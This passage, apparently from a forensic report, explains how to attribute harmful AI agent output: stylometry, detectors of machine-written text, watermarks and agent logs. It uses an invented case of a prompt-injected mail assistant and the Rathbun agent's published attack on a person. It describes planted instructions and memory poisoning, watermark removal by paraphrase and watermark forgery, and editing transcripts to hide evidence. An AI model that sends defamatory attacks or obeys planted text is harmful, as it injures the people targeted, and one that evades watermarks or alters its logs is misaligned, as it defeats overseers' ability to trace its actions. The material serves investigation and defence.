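Suppose a classifier identifies the model behind the false accusation with 98% accuracy. The firm's assistant would have written the letter whether the operator or the stranger ordered it, so the classifier would identify its model 98% of the time under both explanations. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 divided by 0.98, or 1. A perfect classifier would also give a ratio of 1, so greater accuracy would not help distinguish the two explanations.

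Identifying the system prompt from style does not distinguish the two explanations, because the same prompt was in force under both. It might help if the operator had rewritten the prompt shortly before the attack, since the style of the assistant's letters could have changed at that point. But a planted instruction to sound threatening could also change the style. White and colleagues planted no instructions in their experiments, so their results do not show whether the two kinds of change look different.

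The ratio need not be exactly 1, because an operator and a stranger may ask for different things, and some of that difference may show in the letter. But their writing habits mostly disappear when the model puts the request into its own words. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tried to match each language model's rewrite of a personal narrative to its original by style. It succeeded for only 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, and Claude and Gemini left even less of the original style. An agent acting on a one-line order has far less of its author's style to pass on than those models, which had a full text to preserve.

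### Cases where the wording does help

The argument fails when the agent copies an unusual sentence from the stranger's email word for word. But the investigator needs to know how much repetition is normal. For *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) prepared a collection of business emails and removed any message that shared ten or more consecutive tokens with another, to reduce duplication. Ten matching words could come from a standard payment reminder. A match is stronger evidence of copying if the words appear nowhere in the firm's templates or the assistant's earlier letters.

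Style can also help reveal that somebody substituted another model. If the operator's settings name a Google model and the letters read like GPT's, then either the settings are out of date or something redirected the calls. Style works best for detecting a switch between large developers' models. To detect a switch between two versions of one model, an investigator would do better to query the running service. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) describes LLMmap, a tool that identifies 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight specially written queries. It tests only the model running at the time, so the result will be misleading if the provider has changed the model since the letters were written.

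Some agents switch models by design. Rathbun's operator moved the agent between several providers, so posts from different days might look like the work of different writers even though the agent and its persona file were the same. White and colleagues' comparison system would count the agent as a different one after each switch, because its definition of an agent includes the model. But the style of the attack could suggest which provider handled the agent's calls that day and might still have records of them. If one model researched Shambaugh and another drafted the post, the style would be evidence only about the second.

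A person posing as the agent may write differently from it. At the invented firm, an investigator could compare the accusing letters with several hundred that the assistant is known to have written. A clear mismatch would suggest an impostor, a changed model or a changed prompt. A match would be weaker evidence that the assistant wrote the letters, since an impostor could have asked the same model to write them. Detectors that distinguish human from machine writing can also test for a human impostor, and they don't need samples from the agent.

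### Identifying who typed a prompt

People often write prompts and planted emails themselves. If an investigator has other texts that a suspect is known to have written, forensic linguists can compare them with the disputed text, a method called authorship verification. If investigators had a named suspect in the Rathbun case, they could compare the persona file with that person's emails.

LambdaG, the method Barlow and colleagues tested, first hides the topic. It replaces most nouns, verbs and other content words with their part of speech, so that "she paid the invoice after the deadline" becomes "she V the N after the N". It then builds a statistical model of the suspect's grammar, which estimates how probable each word is after the words before it. It builds 30 more models from sentences by other people, and scores each word in the disputed text as follows:

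score = average over the 30 models of log(probability under the suspect's model ÷ probability under the other model)

The method adds up the scores of all the words. A positive total favours the suspect, and a negative one favours somebody else.

The total has the form of a likelihood ratio but greatly exaggerates the evidence, because it counts a repeated habit as new evidence each time. On a scale of powers of ten, a score of 4 would mean 10,000 to 1, and Barlow and colleagues report many raw scores between 50 and 100. Analysts therefore calibrate the scores, using pairs of texts with known authorship to learn how far to shift and shrink each score. As a shortcut, Barlow and colleagues propose multiplying the total by the share of words that occur only once in the disputed text. This method beat standard calibration in about 45% of their tests.

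The usual check on calibrated ratios is a penalty called the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

cost = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

A system that always gives a ratio of 1 has a cost of 1, so a useful system must have a lower cost. Confident errors raise the cost sharply. For two texts by different people, a ratio of 1,000 adds about 10 to the sum used for the second average, whereas a ratio of 2 adds about 1.6. LambdaG's uncalibrated scores had a cost above 1 in every collection of texts on which its developers first tested it.

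Barlow and colleagues tested disputed texts of 100 to 9,500 tokens, including text messages and tweets. Many planted instructions are shorter than 100 tokens. A few misspelled lines in a persona file might rule out a very careful writer, but thousands of people make the same mistakes.

Current models can sometimes identify a writer without being given any suspects or writing samples. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews, never made public, for a 2020 machine-learning conference. It also named the accounts behind 31% of the recent Reddit comments tested. On the public texts, it was right 87% of the time when its stated confidence was 25% or higher.

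These results depend on how much of a person's writing the model is likely to have seen in training. Fable 5.2 identified none of the reviewers whose names it rated as completely unfamiliar. It did better on longer texts, identifying the writer for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. The model used content as well as style. Among published peer reviews, it identified 80% of reviewers who cited their own work, but only 17% of the others. An attacker could exploit this by planting an instruction that cites somebody else's projects. A prolific programmer who types a long prompt may be identifiable, while an operator with little public writing probably is not.

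The human author of a persona file would be even harder to identify if an AI had written the text. Fable 5.2 and the other models in the study named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of the published reviews that Pangram, a commercial detector, had labelled AI-generated.

### Imitation

People imitated each other's writing long before language models. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent her family and friends emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but forensic linguists saw that he used them for a different grammatical purpose. Barlow and colleagues add that he used them even more often than she did.

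Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o samples of real people's emails, text messages or tweets, and had it rewrite another person's text in the same style. They tried four kinds of prompt, from a single sentence to detailed instructions, and tested the results with six authorship verification methods. The imitations failed to pass as the real person's writing. Some methods rejected them more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people, partly because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary.

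Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested how well six newer models could imitate product reviews by 100 people with especially consistent styles. Most of the models did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it copied whole phrases and sentences from the samples far more than human authors repeat themselves. They also cite a study in which more strategic attacks with open-source models fooled verification systems up to 78% of the time, so imitation may still be possible when simple prompting fails.

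Some assistants draft mail in their owner's voice. If the owner denies typing a letter and a verification method rejects the owner as its author, the result modestly supports the denial, but it does not show that the owner didn't order the letter. Famous and prolific writers are easier to imitate. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of Reddit users from their usernames alone. Opus attributed at least one of two imitations to the target for 74 of the 166 users it had rated as familiar and recognised from real comments, and for none of the 149 users it neither knew nor recognised. However, Opus was judging its own imitations, and a human reader or a forensic method might have rejected them.

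### Validation and reporting

Published accuracy scores are a poor guide to how often a method will err in a particular case. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* says that a test should reflect the conditions of the case and use relevant data. To attribute Rathbun's attack to a model, an analyst would therefore need to test the method on blog posts of about 1,100 words from each candidate model, written with the persona file loaded. Scores from tidy essays or customer-service chats would not be enough. Grant (2022), in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, argues that linguists should validate the whole procedure they use to answer a case question, not just a general system. He also discusses contextual bias, the risk that what analysts already know about a case will sway their judgement. As a precaution, someone could compare the texts before learning which operator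 the investigators suspect.

The law review article *Who Wrote This?* treats validity tests and measured error rates as the basis of reliable authorship evidence. A forensic linguist who uses likelihood ratios reports only the ratio and leaves the probability of authorship to whoever weighs the other evidence. For example, a careful linguist might report that the wording of a prompt is 50 times more probable if the suspect typed it than if another English-speaking programmer did.

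The second half of that comparison needs as much care as the first. Some lines in Rathbun's persona file may have come from the agent's own revisions. An analyst who compared the suspect only with other people could get a high ratio without considering the agent, one of the main alternatives.

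## Detectors of machine-written text and their limits

A detector of machine-written text compares a disputed message with human and machine writing in general, so it can help test whether an impostor typed the false accusation in the invented mail case. Most detectors are either trained classifiers or tests of how predictable the text is to a language model. Watermarking instead requires the provider to mark the text while the model is writing it.

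### Classifiers and probability tests

Trained classifiers, such as the commercial detector Pangram, learn from large collections of text labeled as human or machine. Pangram's developers repeatedly retrain it on "hard negatives", human texts that are easily mistaken for machine writing, to reduce false accusations. A classifier can be accurate, but its verdict on a particular text is difficult to check. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a plagiarism checker can show the source of a copied passage, whereas an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score.

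A probability test runs the text through a language model and measures how well the model predicts each token. Models tend to choose words they rate as probable, so their writing is usually more predictable than a person's. The simplest score is an average:

score = average over all tokens of log(probability of the token, given the tokens before it)

A detector gives a text a score and labels it machine-written if the score is above a threshold. DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and checks whether a language model assigns the altered versions a lower probability, as it usually does when the passage is machine-written. Binoculars compares how predictable the text is under two related models. GPTZero, a commercial detector, also measures how much predictability varies across the text.

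### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) traces the idea to a method that Google Translate presumably used to keep its output out of future training data. In a well-known 2023 version, software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists, then makes the model favour the green tokens. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens without running the model.

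Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each next token through a tournament. According to *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026), the software uses the preceding text and secret keys to give every token in the vocabulary a series of random scores, each 0 or 1. It then draws candidates according to the model's usual probabilities and pairs them off. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances to the next round, which uses a new set of scores, until one token is left.

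A simplified version with one round shows how detection works. The software draws two candidate tokens. If they are different, the winner has a three in four chance of scoring 1, because it scores 1 whenever at least one candidate does. If they are the same, the chance is one in two, as it would be without a watermark.

Suppose the candidates differ at half of the positions in a 200-token letter. The watermarked letter should contain about 100 × ¾ + 100 × ½ = 125 tokens that score 1. An unmarked letter would contain 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ¼), or about 7.1. The test measures the difference in standard deviations:

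z = (125 − 100) ÷ 7.1 ≈ 3.5

An unmarked letter would score this high by chance about one time in 4,000. A 40-token note with the same proportion would have 25 tokens that score 1, which would happen by chance about one time in 13. Real systems use more rounds, 30 in one common configuration, which gives more evidence from each token. Extra rounds don't help where the model has only one plausible next token, so the mark is weak in code. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* that it may also fail on short or factual passages.

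This test's main advantage is that an analyst can calculate its false positive rate instead of estimating it from examples. SynthID-Text's developers also proposed a trained detector, but *TextSeal* (2026) does not use it because the detector's performance fell sharply on unfamiliar kinds of text. The paper calls a calculable error rate essential for legal use, since a false positive may amount to a wrongful accusation.

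Google added the SynthID-Text watermark to its Gemini chatbots in 2024, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Simons' *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026) reports that Anthropic based Claude's watermark on the same method. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the mark applies worldwide and covers supported models used through the API, the programming interface that most agents use. In a later version of the page, Anthropic warns that several older models may not mark text reliably if the operator changes the settings that control word choice.

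OpenAI made its watermark optional for API users in October 2026, and planned to mark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports the company's test results. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages, but only 17% after someone had changed a quarter of the words. After such edits, a detected mark would still be strong evidence that the text was watermarked, with a likelihood ratio of about 17. A missing mark would mean very little, because the detector would miss 83% of marked passages. Text would also carry no mark if the operator never turned the watermark on, or ran an open-weight model and omitted it.

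### How similar human and machine text can be

If people and models produce the same kinds of text, there is a limit to how much detectors can improve. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) expresses this limit using the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

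The texts that a detector flags are one such set. The share of machine texts it flags therefore cannot exceed the share of human texts it flags by more than TV:

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

The true positive rate also cannot exceed 1. Averaging this upper limit over every false positive rate from 0 to 1 gives a bound on the AUC:

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector could catch at most 21% of machine text. Catching 90% at that rate would require a distance of at least 0.89.

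The theorem doesn't determine the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text for current models. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to fall as models improved, and their estimates fell as model size increased. However, those estimates came from artificial data and four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. A watermark can also make TV large by giving machine text a pattern that human writing lacks.

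Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but objected to generalizing from the single-sample case. With several independent texts from the same source, small differences add up, and the TV between the collections of human and machine texts approaches 1. The number of texts required grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is measured for a single text, so halving it quadruples the number required. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 with two passages instead of one. Longer passages also improved detection, even after automatic paraphrasing, which lowered performance by about 15%.

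An incident may supply enough text to test whether software runs an account, since Rathbun's website and the busier Moltbook accounts contain many posts. But twenty nearly identical letters to different customers provide little more evidence than one, because the letters are not independent. Combining texts also assumes that they all came from the same source. If an impostor wrote one letter and the assistant wrote several hundred others, the combined result would hardly change, so the disputed letter has to be tested alone, however short it is.

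### Measured error rates

In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) tested three probability-based detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens. They set a threshold for Binoculars on 200-token passages, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. At that threshold, Binoculars wrongly flagged 16.7% of human passages at 50 tokens and 29.4% at 10, because an average over fewer tokens varies more. The simple log-probability test, at its own threshold, wrongly flagged only 1% of human passages at 10 tokens, but it could barely detect machine text at that length.

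Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average false positive rate back to 5%. Binoculars then caught 59% of machine passages at 200 tokens, 22% at 50 and 11% at 10. False positives also varied by genre. At 50 tokens, the log-probability threshold flagged 13.2% of human-written Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of human-written news passages. Janga and Zhan generated the text with small open-weight models and did not test commercial detectors, so their results are better evidence of how length affects detection than of how well the best available tools perform.

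Commercial detectors do much better on longer text. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. The human passages predate ChatGPT and came from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages, either from a short prompt or by imitating five samples from one of these 99 people.

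| Detector | Human text flagged as AI | Plainly prompted AI text missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

A detector with no false positives among the 495 human passages could still have an underlying false positive rate of about 0.6%, even if the passages were independent. Originality.ai's errors were mostly in fiction, where it flagged 10% of human passages. The gap between a detector's true and false positive rates also gives a rough lower limit on TV. For Pangram that gap was about 0.9 even with imitations, so TV for text of this length was still well above the 0.2 in the earlier example.

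The University of Chicago working paper *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* compared detectors at a fixed limit on false accusations. Only Pangram kept its false positive rate to 0.5% without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. According to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*, Pangram was also the most reliable on texts under 50 words, which Originality.ai often rejected. GPTZero says the researchers read the wrong field in its software's output, and ranks itself first in its own rerun of the test. GPTZero has an obvious interest in that result, but reading the wrong field could affect the comparison.

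Results for non-native writers vary even more between detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) examined 135,389 academic documents by non-native English speakers, each before and after a human editor revised it. On the documents written before ChatGPT, 13 freely available detectors had false positive rates from 0% to 100%. The simple probability tests flagged almost everything, while Binoculars flagged almost nothing. The study included no AI-written texts, so a low false positive rate does not show that a detector can identify them.

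After the same human edits, the share of documents flagged by MAGE, a classifier, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT, a probability test, rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. After a colleague corrects some grammar, one detector could therefore flag an innocent writer's text while another does not.

Older results may not hold for current products. *Are AI Detectors Accurate?* cites a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which detectors misclassified over 61% of essays by non-native speakers. According to GradPilot, Pangram later reported no false positives on the same essays, but Pangram ran the test itself and the essays were already public. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, and many disputed emails are shorter than that.

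When a person and a model both contribute to a text, the correct label is unclear. *Are AI Detectors Accurate?* also cites a 2025 study by Saha and Feizi, who asked GPT-4o to polish human texts lightly. Individual detectors flagged between 10% and 75% of the polished texts. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a document as mixed. That label may suit a letter that an operator drafted and an assistant revised, but it does not show who contributed the harmful sentence.

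Rewriting can hide a machine's involvement. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues ran watermarked 300-token passages through a paraphrasing model several times. This cut the detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7% at a false positive rate of 1%. In *Who Can You Hide Behind?* (2026), an AI system rewrote texts in the styles of different authors, and QuillBot's detector scored the results. Every rewrite in ten of the styles scored 0%, while six styles averaged above 50%. The study did not vary style, source text and prompt independently, so it doesn't establish which of them caused the low scores.

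### When few texts are machine-written

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the texts it flags if machine-written texts are rare. Suppose a regulator scans 10,000 letters, of which 100 are machine-written, with a detector that catches 90% of machine text and has a false positive rate of 1%. It will flag 90 machine-written letters and 99 human ones, so fewer than half of its flags will be correct. If only 10 letters are machine-written, it will flag 9 of them and about 100 human letters, so about 8% of its flags will be correct. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* calls a false positive rate of 1% too high for many practical uses, including education.

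At the firm, the problem is reversed because the assistant writes nearly all of the mail. Suppose it sent 9,990 messages and an impostor typed 10. A detector that misses 1% of machine text would label about 100 of the assistant's messages as human, along with the impostor's 10, so only about 9% of the "human" labels would be right. If the assistant had a strong persona and the detector missed 10% of its messages, as Pangram did with imitations, only about 1% would be right. To find an impostor, an investigator needs to know how often the detector misses machine text, a rate that is less familiar than its false positive rate.

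An investigator examining a disputed letter may have other evidence that a human impostor wrote it, such as a login from an unfamiliar computer. If that evidence already makes an impostor 20% likely, a "human" verdict from a detector that mislabels 1% of machine text as human would raise the probability to about 96%. A detector that mislabels 10% would raise it to about 71%. Binoculars would raise it to only about 23% for a 50-token message, because it labels most machine texts that short as human.

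### What a verdict adds to an investigation

In most incidents involving an agent, nobody disputes that a machine wrote the message, and a detector's result does not help to show what prompted it. If the model copied its wording from a stranger's email, the result would reflect how the stranger wrote that email, by hand or with another AI.

Detectors are more useful when the dispute is about whether a human posed as the agent. The attack on Shambaugh was about 1,100 words, more than long enough for commercial detectors to work well. If a detector tested on posts by similar agents classified it as AI-written, that would be good evidence that nobody had typed it by hand. But this would reduce only part of the 5% probability Shambaugh gave to human authorship, because the 5% also covers a post produced in a chat session. The ratio between his 75% and 20% estimates would barely change.

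Investigators may also want to know whether a person typed a line in a prompt. The misspelled lines in Rathbun's persona file are far too short for a detector to classify reliably. On 10-token passages, Binoculars flagged 10.5% of machine texts and 5.9% of human ones, a likelihood ratio of less than two. The misspellings are probably better evidence, because language models rarely make such mistakes unless asked to. A detector could assess a longer passage, but it would not identify who typed it. In the mail case, people might have typed both the operator's instruction and the stranger's planted text.

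A watermark can identify the provider more directly than style can. If the accusing letter carried Claude's mark, an investigator would have a good reason to ask Anthropic for records of the relevant calls. But the customer who received the letter probably couldn't check for the mark, because Anthropic limits its detector to organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, media and researchers, and to businesses that have to check their own Claude output. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic had published no false positive or false negative rates as of August 2026.

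Even a genuine mark does not prove that Claude originated the accusation. Anthropic notes that people use Claude to proofread, translate and summarise, and that the result can carry a mark although the ideas or text came from elsewhere. An impostor could write an accusation and ask Claude to improve it. If the stranger had used Claude to write the planted email, passages that the firm's assistant copied from it might carry Anthropic's mark even if the assistant ran on another company's model.

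Someone may also forge a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a model with a green-list watermark many times, worked out which words the watermark favoured, and used them to make human text pass as watermarked. They also cite later work that trained a second model on marked text to reproduce its watermark. Those attacks targeted earlier systems and don't show how easily someone could forge Claude's watermark. An impostor with access to Claude would find it simpler to have Claude write the letter.

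A simple watermark is only present or absent, but future watermarks might carry more information. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) tests marks that hide 16, 32 or 64 bits in the text. A provider could in principle use those bits for an account number, which would connect an anonymous agent such as Rathbun to its operator's account. The mark on the firm's letter would then identify the firm, but it wouldn't show whether the accusation came from the firm's own prompt or from the stranger's email.

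## What an agent's stored records preserve and omit

The computer that runs an agent may keep a record of the instructions the agent received and the actions it took. To find out what OpenClaw keeps, Gruber and Hilgert installed it on a virtual machine. They then set up the agent, sent it text and voice messages, added calendar events and had it start subagents, the temporary helpers that an agent launches for part of a task. After each action, they saved an image of the disk and used software to list every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed its name, contents or timestamps since the previous image. They filtered out the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had entered.

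Because the researchers knew what they had done at each step, they could link files to actions with some confidence. They tested version 2026.2.2-3 on Linux. The version number suggests it was released in the month of Rathbun's attack. They did not examine the computer's working memory or network traffic.

### Five groups of records

Almost all the records were in a hidden folder named .openclaw in the user's home directory. Gruber and Hilgert sorted them into five groups, which resemble what a detective would want to know about a human suspect. One group consists of reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Here is how the groups apply to the invented mail assistant.

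| Group | Records in OpenClaw | What they might show about the false accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reasoning traces, changes of model | Whether the model mentioned the stranger's email before it wrote the letters |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, persona file, skills, account credentials | Whether the operator's instructions went further than bluntness |
| Knowledge | Daily and long-term memory files, search index | Whether the assistant had saved a planted instruction earlier |
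| Communication | Users' messages, attachments, channel settings | Whether anyone asked for the letters, and from which account |
| Actions | Tool calls and results, scheduled jobs, subagent records | Whether the assistant opened the email before it sent the letters |

Gruber and Hilgert also fitted two published inventories into these groups, one for Microsoft's AutoGen agent framework and one for the ChatGPT phone app. Every item fit, but the reasoning and action groups were nearly empty for both systems. The phone app doesn't act through local tools. AutoGen runs agents, but its developers had deprecated its runtime logging, and the earlier investigators had not looked for reasoning traces. An operator's choice of software can therefore determine how much an investigator can learn.

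### Tracing an action to its origin

The session transcript is the most detailed record. Each entry has an identifier and a reference to the entry it follows, so an investigator can trace a harmful act backwards. A tool call appears as a pair of entries. The request contains the tool's name, its arguments and a unique identifier. The result contains the same identifier, the output, the time and an error flag. In the mail case, one pair would contain the stranger's email and a later pair would contain the accusing letter. An investigator could then establish the order of events and compare the exact wording, but would have to replay the session without the email to test whether the email made a difference.

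The transcript can also help identify who gave the agent instructions. Telegram messages include the sender's display name, username and numeric ID, which would distinguish the owner's instructions from those of anyone else who could message the agent. Entries marking a change of model would show which provider's model Rathbun was using when it drafted the attack on Shambaugh.

An operator may never have seen much of the transcript. With some models, OpenClaw sends the user only the final answer and hides the reasoning and tool calls. The operator can therefore honestly deny knowing about an act that their own computer recorded in full.

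OpenClaw keeps backups of its main settings file, each with the date of the last change. An investigator can approximate the settings in force during an incident by using the latest backup from before it. Comparing successive backups might show that the operator had recently changed the model or opened a new channel for messages. These backups don't include the separate persona file, but the transcript can partly make up for that because it records any edits the agent makes with its own tools. If Rathbun had added the lines about free speech and not standing down, its transcripts should contain those edits, along with whatever it had read just before. If the transcripts were complete and contained no such edits, the operator would be the more likely author.

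Memory files show what the agent could recall, but not necessarily where the information came from. OpenClaw adds notes to a dated file when a user asks it to remember something, and instructs the agent to read the two most recent of these files at the start of each session. To trace a suspicious note to its source, which could be a stranger's email from weeks before, an investigator has to find the session in which the agent wrote the note and read backwards from there.

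OpenClaw stores each scheduled job's timetable, instructions and run history, so an investigator can read the instructions the agent was given. But an empty job list does not rule out a standing order, because Gruber and Hilgert found that the same request for a reminder could produce either a scheduled job or a new line in HEARTBEAT.md, a file of routine tasks. OpenClaw created its structural files consistently from run to run, but the model's reasoning, choice of tools and memory notes varied.

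Gruber and Hilgert suggest classifying each action as directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. This scheme has no class for actions prompted by a stranger's text. An investigator who followed it literally might attribute the false accusation to the agent's own initiative, because no user had asked for it. To cover such cases, the scheme needs another class for actions prompted by instructions in tool results.

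### Gaps in the records

The tested version of OpenClaw did not save the context window, which was the most serious gap in its records. The session index sometimes listed the files that OpenClaw had inserted into the window and their lengths, but this list could be limited to the latest run. An investigator had to reconstruct the rest from transcripts, memory files and file dates.

OpenClaw has since narrowed this gap. According to OpenClaw's *Trajectory bundles*, the software now records the compiled context, the submitted prompt and the available tools by default. It keeps the most recent 10 MiB for each session and deletes runs older than 14 days. If every run stored a system prompt of about 38,000 characters, as in OpenClaw's sample readout, the prompts alone would fill that space after about 270 runs, which is less than four days for an agent that runs every 20 minutes in one session.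 OpenClaw also truncates very long entries, and an operator can turn off recording with one setting.

The evidence has also moved. According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, transcripts and session records are now in a database, and the separate files Gruber and Hilgert examined are old data or archives. An investigator who relied on their file paths could miss all the recent records.

Runtime logs record the software's internal events. The tested version of OpenClaw deleted log files older than 24 hours when it started, so an investigator who restarted the agent to examine it could destroy evidence. OpenClaw still removes dated logs after 24 hours.

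According to *Store maintenance and retention*, OpenClaw by default keeps the sessions of isolated scheduled jobs for 24 hours and the history of those runs for seven days. Three days after a harmful run, the history might still show that the run happened, but its transcript might survive only in an archive, if at all. Ordinary conversations last longer. When a user deletes one, OpenClaw by default keeps a compressed copy with no age limit, though it may remove old copies when it runs short of allotted disk space.

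The transcript doesn't record changes made outside the agent's tools. If an operator edits the persona file in a text editor, the file's timestamp may show that it changed, but not what it contained before. An operator could write an order to retaliate and remove it after the attack, or tone down the file before releasing it, and Rathbun's operator had six days to do either.

Even a complete transcript may contain only part of the model's reasoning, because OpenClaw can save only what the provider sends. Gruber and Hilgert report that the providers of Claude and Gemini send summaries of the reasoning, and describe the accompanying "thought signatures" as an encrypted form of it. They found the summaries from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detailed and useful. A full reasoning trace may still omit what shaped an answer.

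When an agent starts a subagent, the subagent's transcript shows the assigned task as a message from the "user", so someone reading only that transcript might blame a person for an order that another agent wrote. The parent's transcript contains the call that started the subagent, with the task and the new session's identifier, so an investigator can match the two. A separate list of subagent runs is less dependable because OpenClaw may delete the list's entries an hour after creating them.

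OpenClaw also masks passwords, card numbers and similar details before it saves a transcript, but it passes the real values to the tool. In a dispute about a card payment, the stored tool call might therefore not show the number the agent used.

### Comparing logs with transcripts

Runtime logs record the start and end of each tool call, using the same identifier as the transcript. If a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. Suppose an administrator at the invented firm tried to conceal poor security by deleting the transcript entries that showed the assistant opening the stranger's email. The log might still contain the identifier and time of that call. Gruber and Hilgert released a program that looks for such mismatches.

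The paper presents a mismatch between the two records as a possible sign of tampering, but gives no figures for how often one occurs without tampering. A crash, for example, might interrupt one record but not the other. The check also works only if someone copied the logs before OpenClaw deleted them.

A match between the two records is weak evidence that the operator is honest, because an operator who controls the computer can edit both. OpenClaw's newer recording of the context window is another record to compare, but it is stored in the same database as the transcript, so anyone who can alter one could probably alter the other. Tamper-evident logs are designed to make such edits detectable.

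### Finding where the harmful text entered

Some records describe an agent's actions too broadly to show where planted text came in. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a user's complaint about false information in a report by GPT-Researcher, a program that gathers material and writes research reports. The investigation began with the trajectory log, the stored sequence of the agent's inputs, messages, tool calls and results. This log contained the user's question (whether Nvidia's share price was rising), the research plan, links to web pages and a list of requests to the model's provider.

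The analyst suspected that the model had invented the information or that someone had manipulated a web page or poisoned the program's document collection. The log was enough to rule out the model and the web pages. But it did not record function calls in the program's code, so the analyst could not use it to identify the compromise entry point, Cai and colleagues' term for the call that first brought in the false content.

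The source code contained 1,895 calls that could have let in untrusted content. The analyst matched messages in the log to the lines of code that produce them, and discarded calls on paths that could not lead to those lines. This removed only a fifth of the calls, leaving 1,518. Checking them by hand would have taken hours, since it is often hard to tell from the surrounding code what a call is for. The call responsible was a generic instruction to load a file, and the analyst had to trace several other pieces of code to see that it read from the document collection.

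Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin to speed up this search. Developers first label the functions that exchange data with outside sources, such as web pages, or with internal ones, such as memory. Origin then follows data through the code from every possible entry call and sorts functions by role, such as receiving input, recalling stored information, assembling prompts or taking action. An analyst can ask, for example, which data could have passed from stored information into a prompt and then into an action. For the Nvidia report, this query cut the variables to examine from 7,284 to 2,213. The analyst then used a second query to trace paths between two chosen points and found the file-loading call.

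Cai and colleagues tested Origin on eight attacks against five applications. In each case the analyst was left with one candidate, which was correct. Five cases took two queries each, and the other three took four because the attacker had planted text that a later run retrieved. The researchers also gave three existing code-analysis tools the correct start and end points, and those tools succeeded in one of 24 attempts.

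These results are promising but come from a small test in which the researchers knew the answers. Cai and colleagues also added one of Origin's sorting rules after their case studies exposed a gap, then evaluated the tool on the same eight attacks, so the results don't show how well the rules would work on an unfamiliar application. Origin assigned many functions to the wrong role, with precision between 70% and 88%, but it still found the entry points.

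An entry point is a place in a program, so finding it may not identify who is responsible. In an attack on Quivr, a chat assistant, a crafted message entered the assistant's memory and later influenced another user's conversation. Origin traced the message to the function that receives chat messages. This would help distinguish injected text from a faulty model or a bad system prompt, but all users' messages pass through that function, so only a record of those messages could identify the sender.

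Cai and colleagues restrict Origin to applications with a fixed workflow, in which the program's code decides the order of steps. They exclude agents like OpenClaw because the model chooses its next action during the run, so the code alone cannot show which tool brought in the planted text. One of the five applications, SWE-agent, contains a model-driven loop, but the attack's entry point and harmful effect were both outside that loop. The invented mail assistant is also beyond Origin's scope, but if its software kept transcripts like OpenClaw's, they would include the tool call that opened the stranger's email.

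### The order in which evidence disappears

Investigators of ordinary computers try to collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapted this practice to AI systems and proposed the following order, from the quickest to disappear to the most durable:

1. Memory on the chips that run the model, which new data may overwrite within a single request.
2. The assembled context window, which usually vanishes with the request unless software logs it.
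3. Tool calls and other network traffic in transit, which investigators can capture only if recording is already on.
4. The agent software's working memory on its host computer.
5. Logs of requests and responses.
6. The document stores that the agent searches, which change as people add and remove material.
7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and its memory.
8. The model's weights.
9. The training data and the history of how the provider produced the model.

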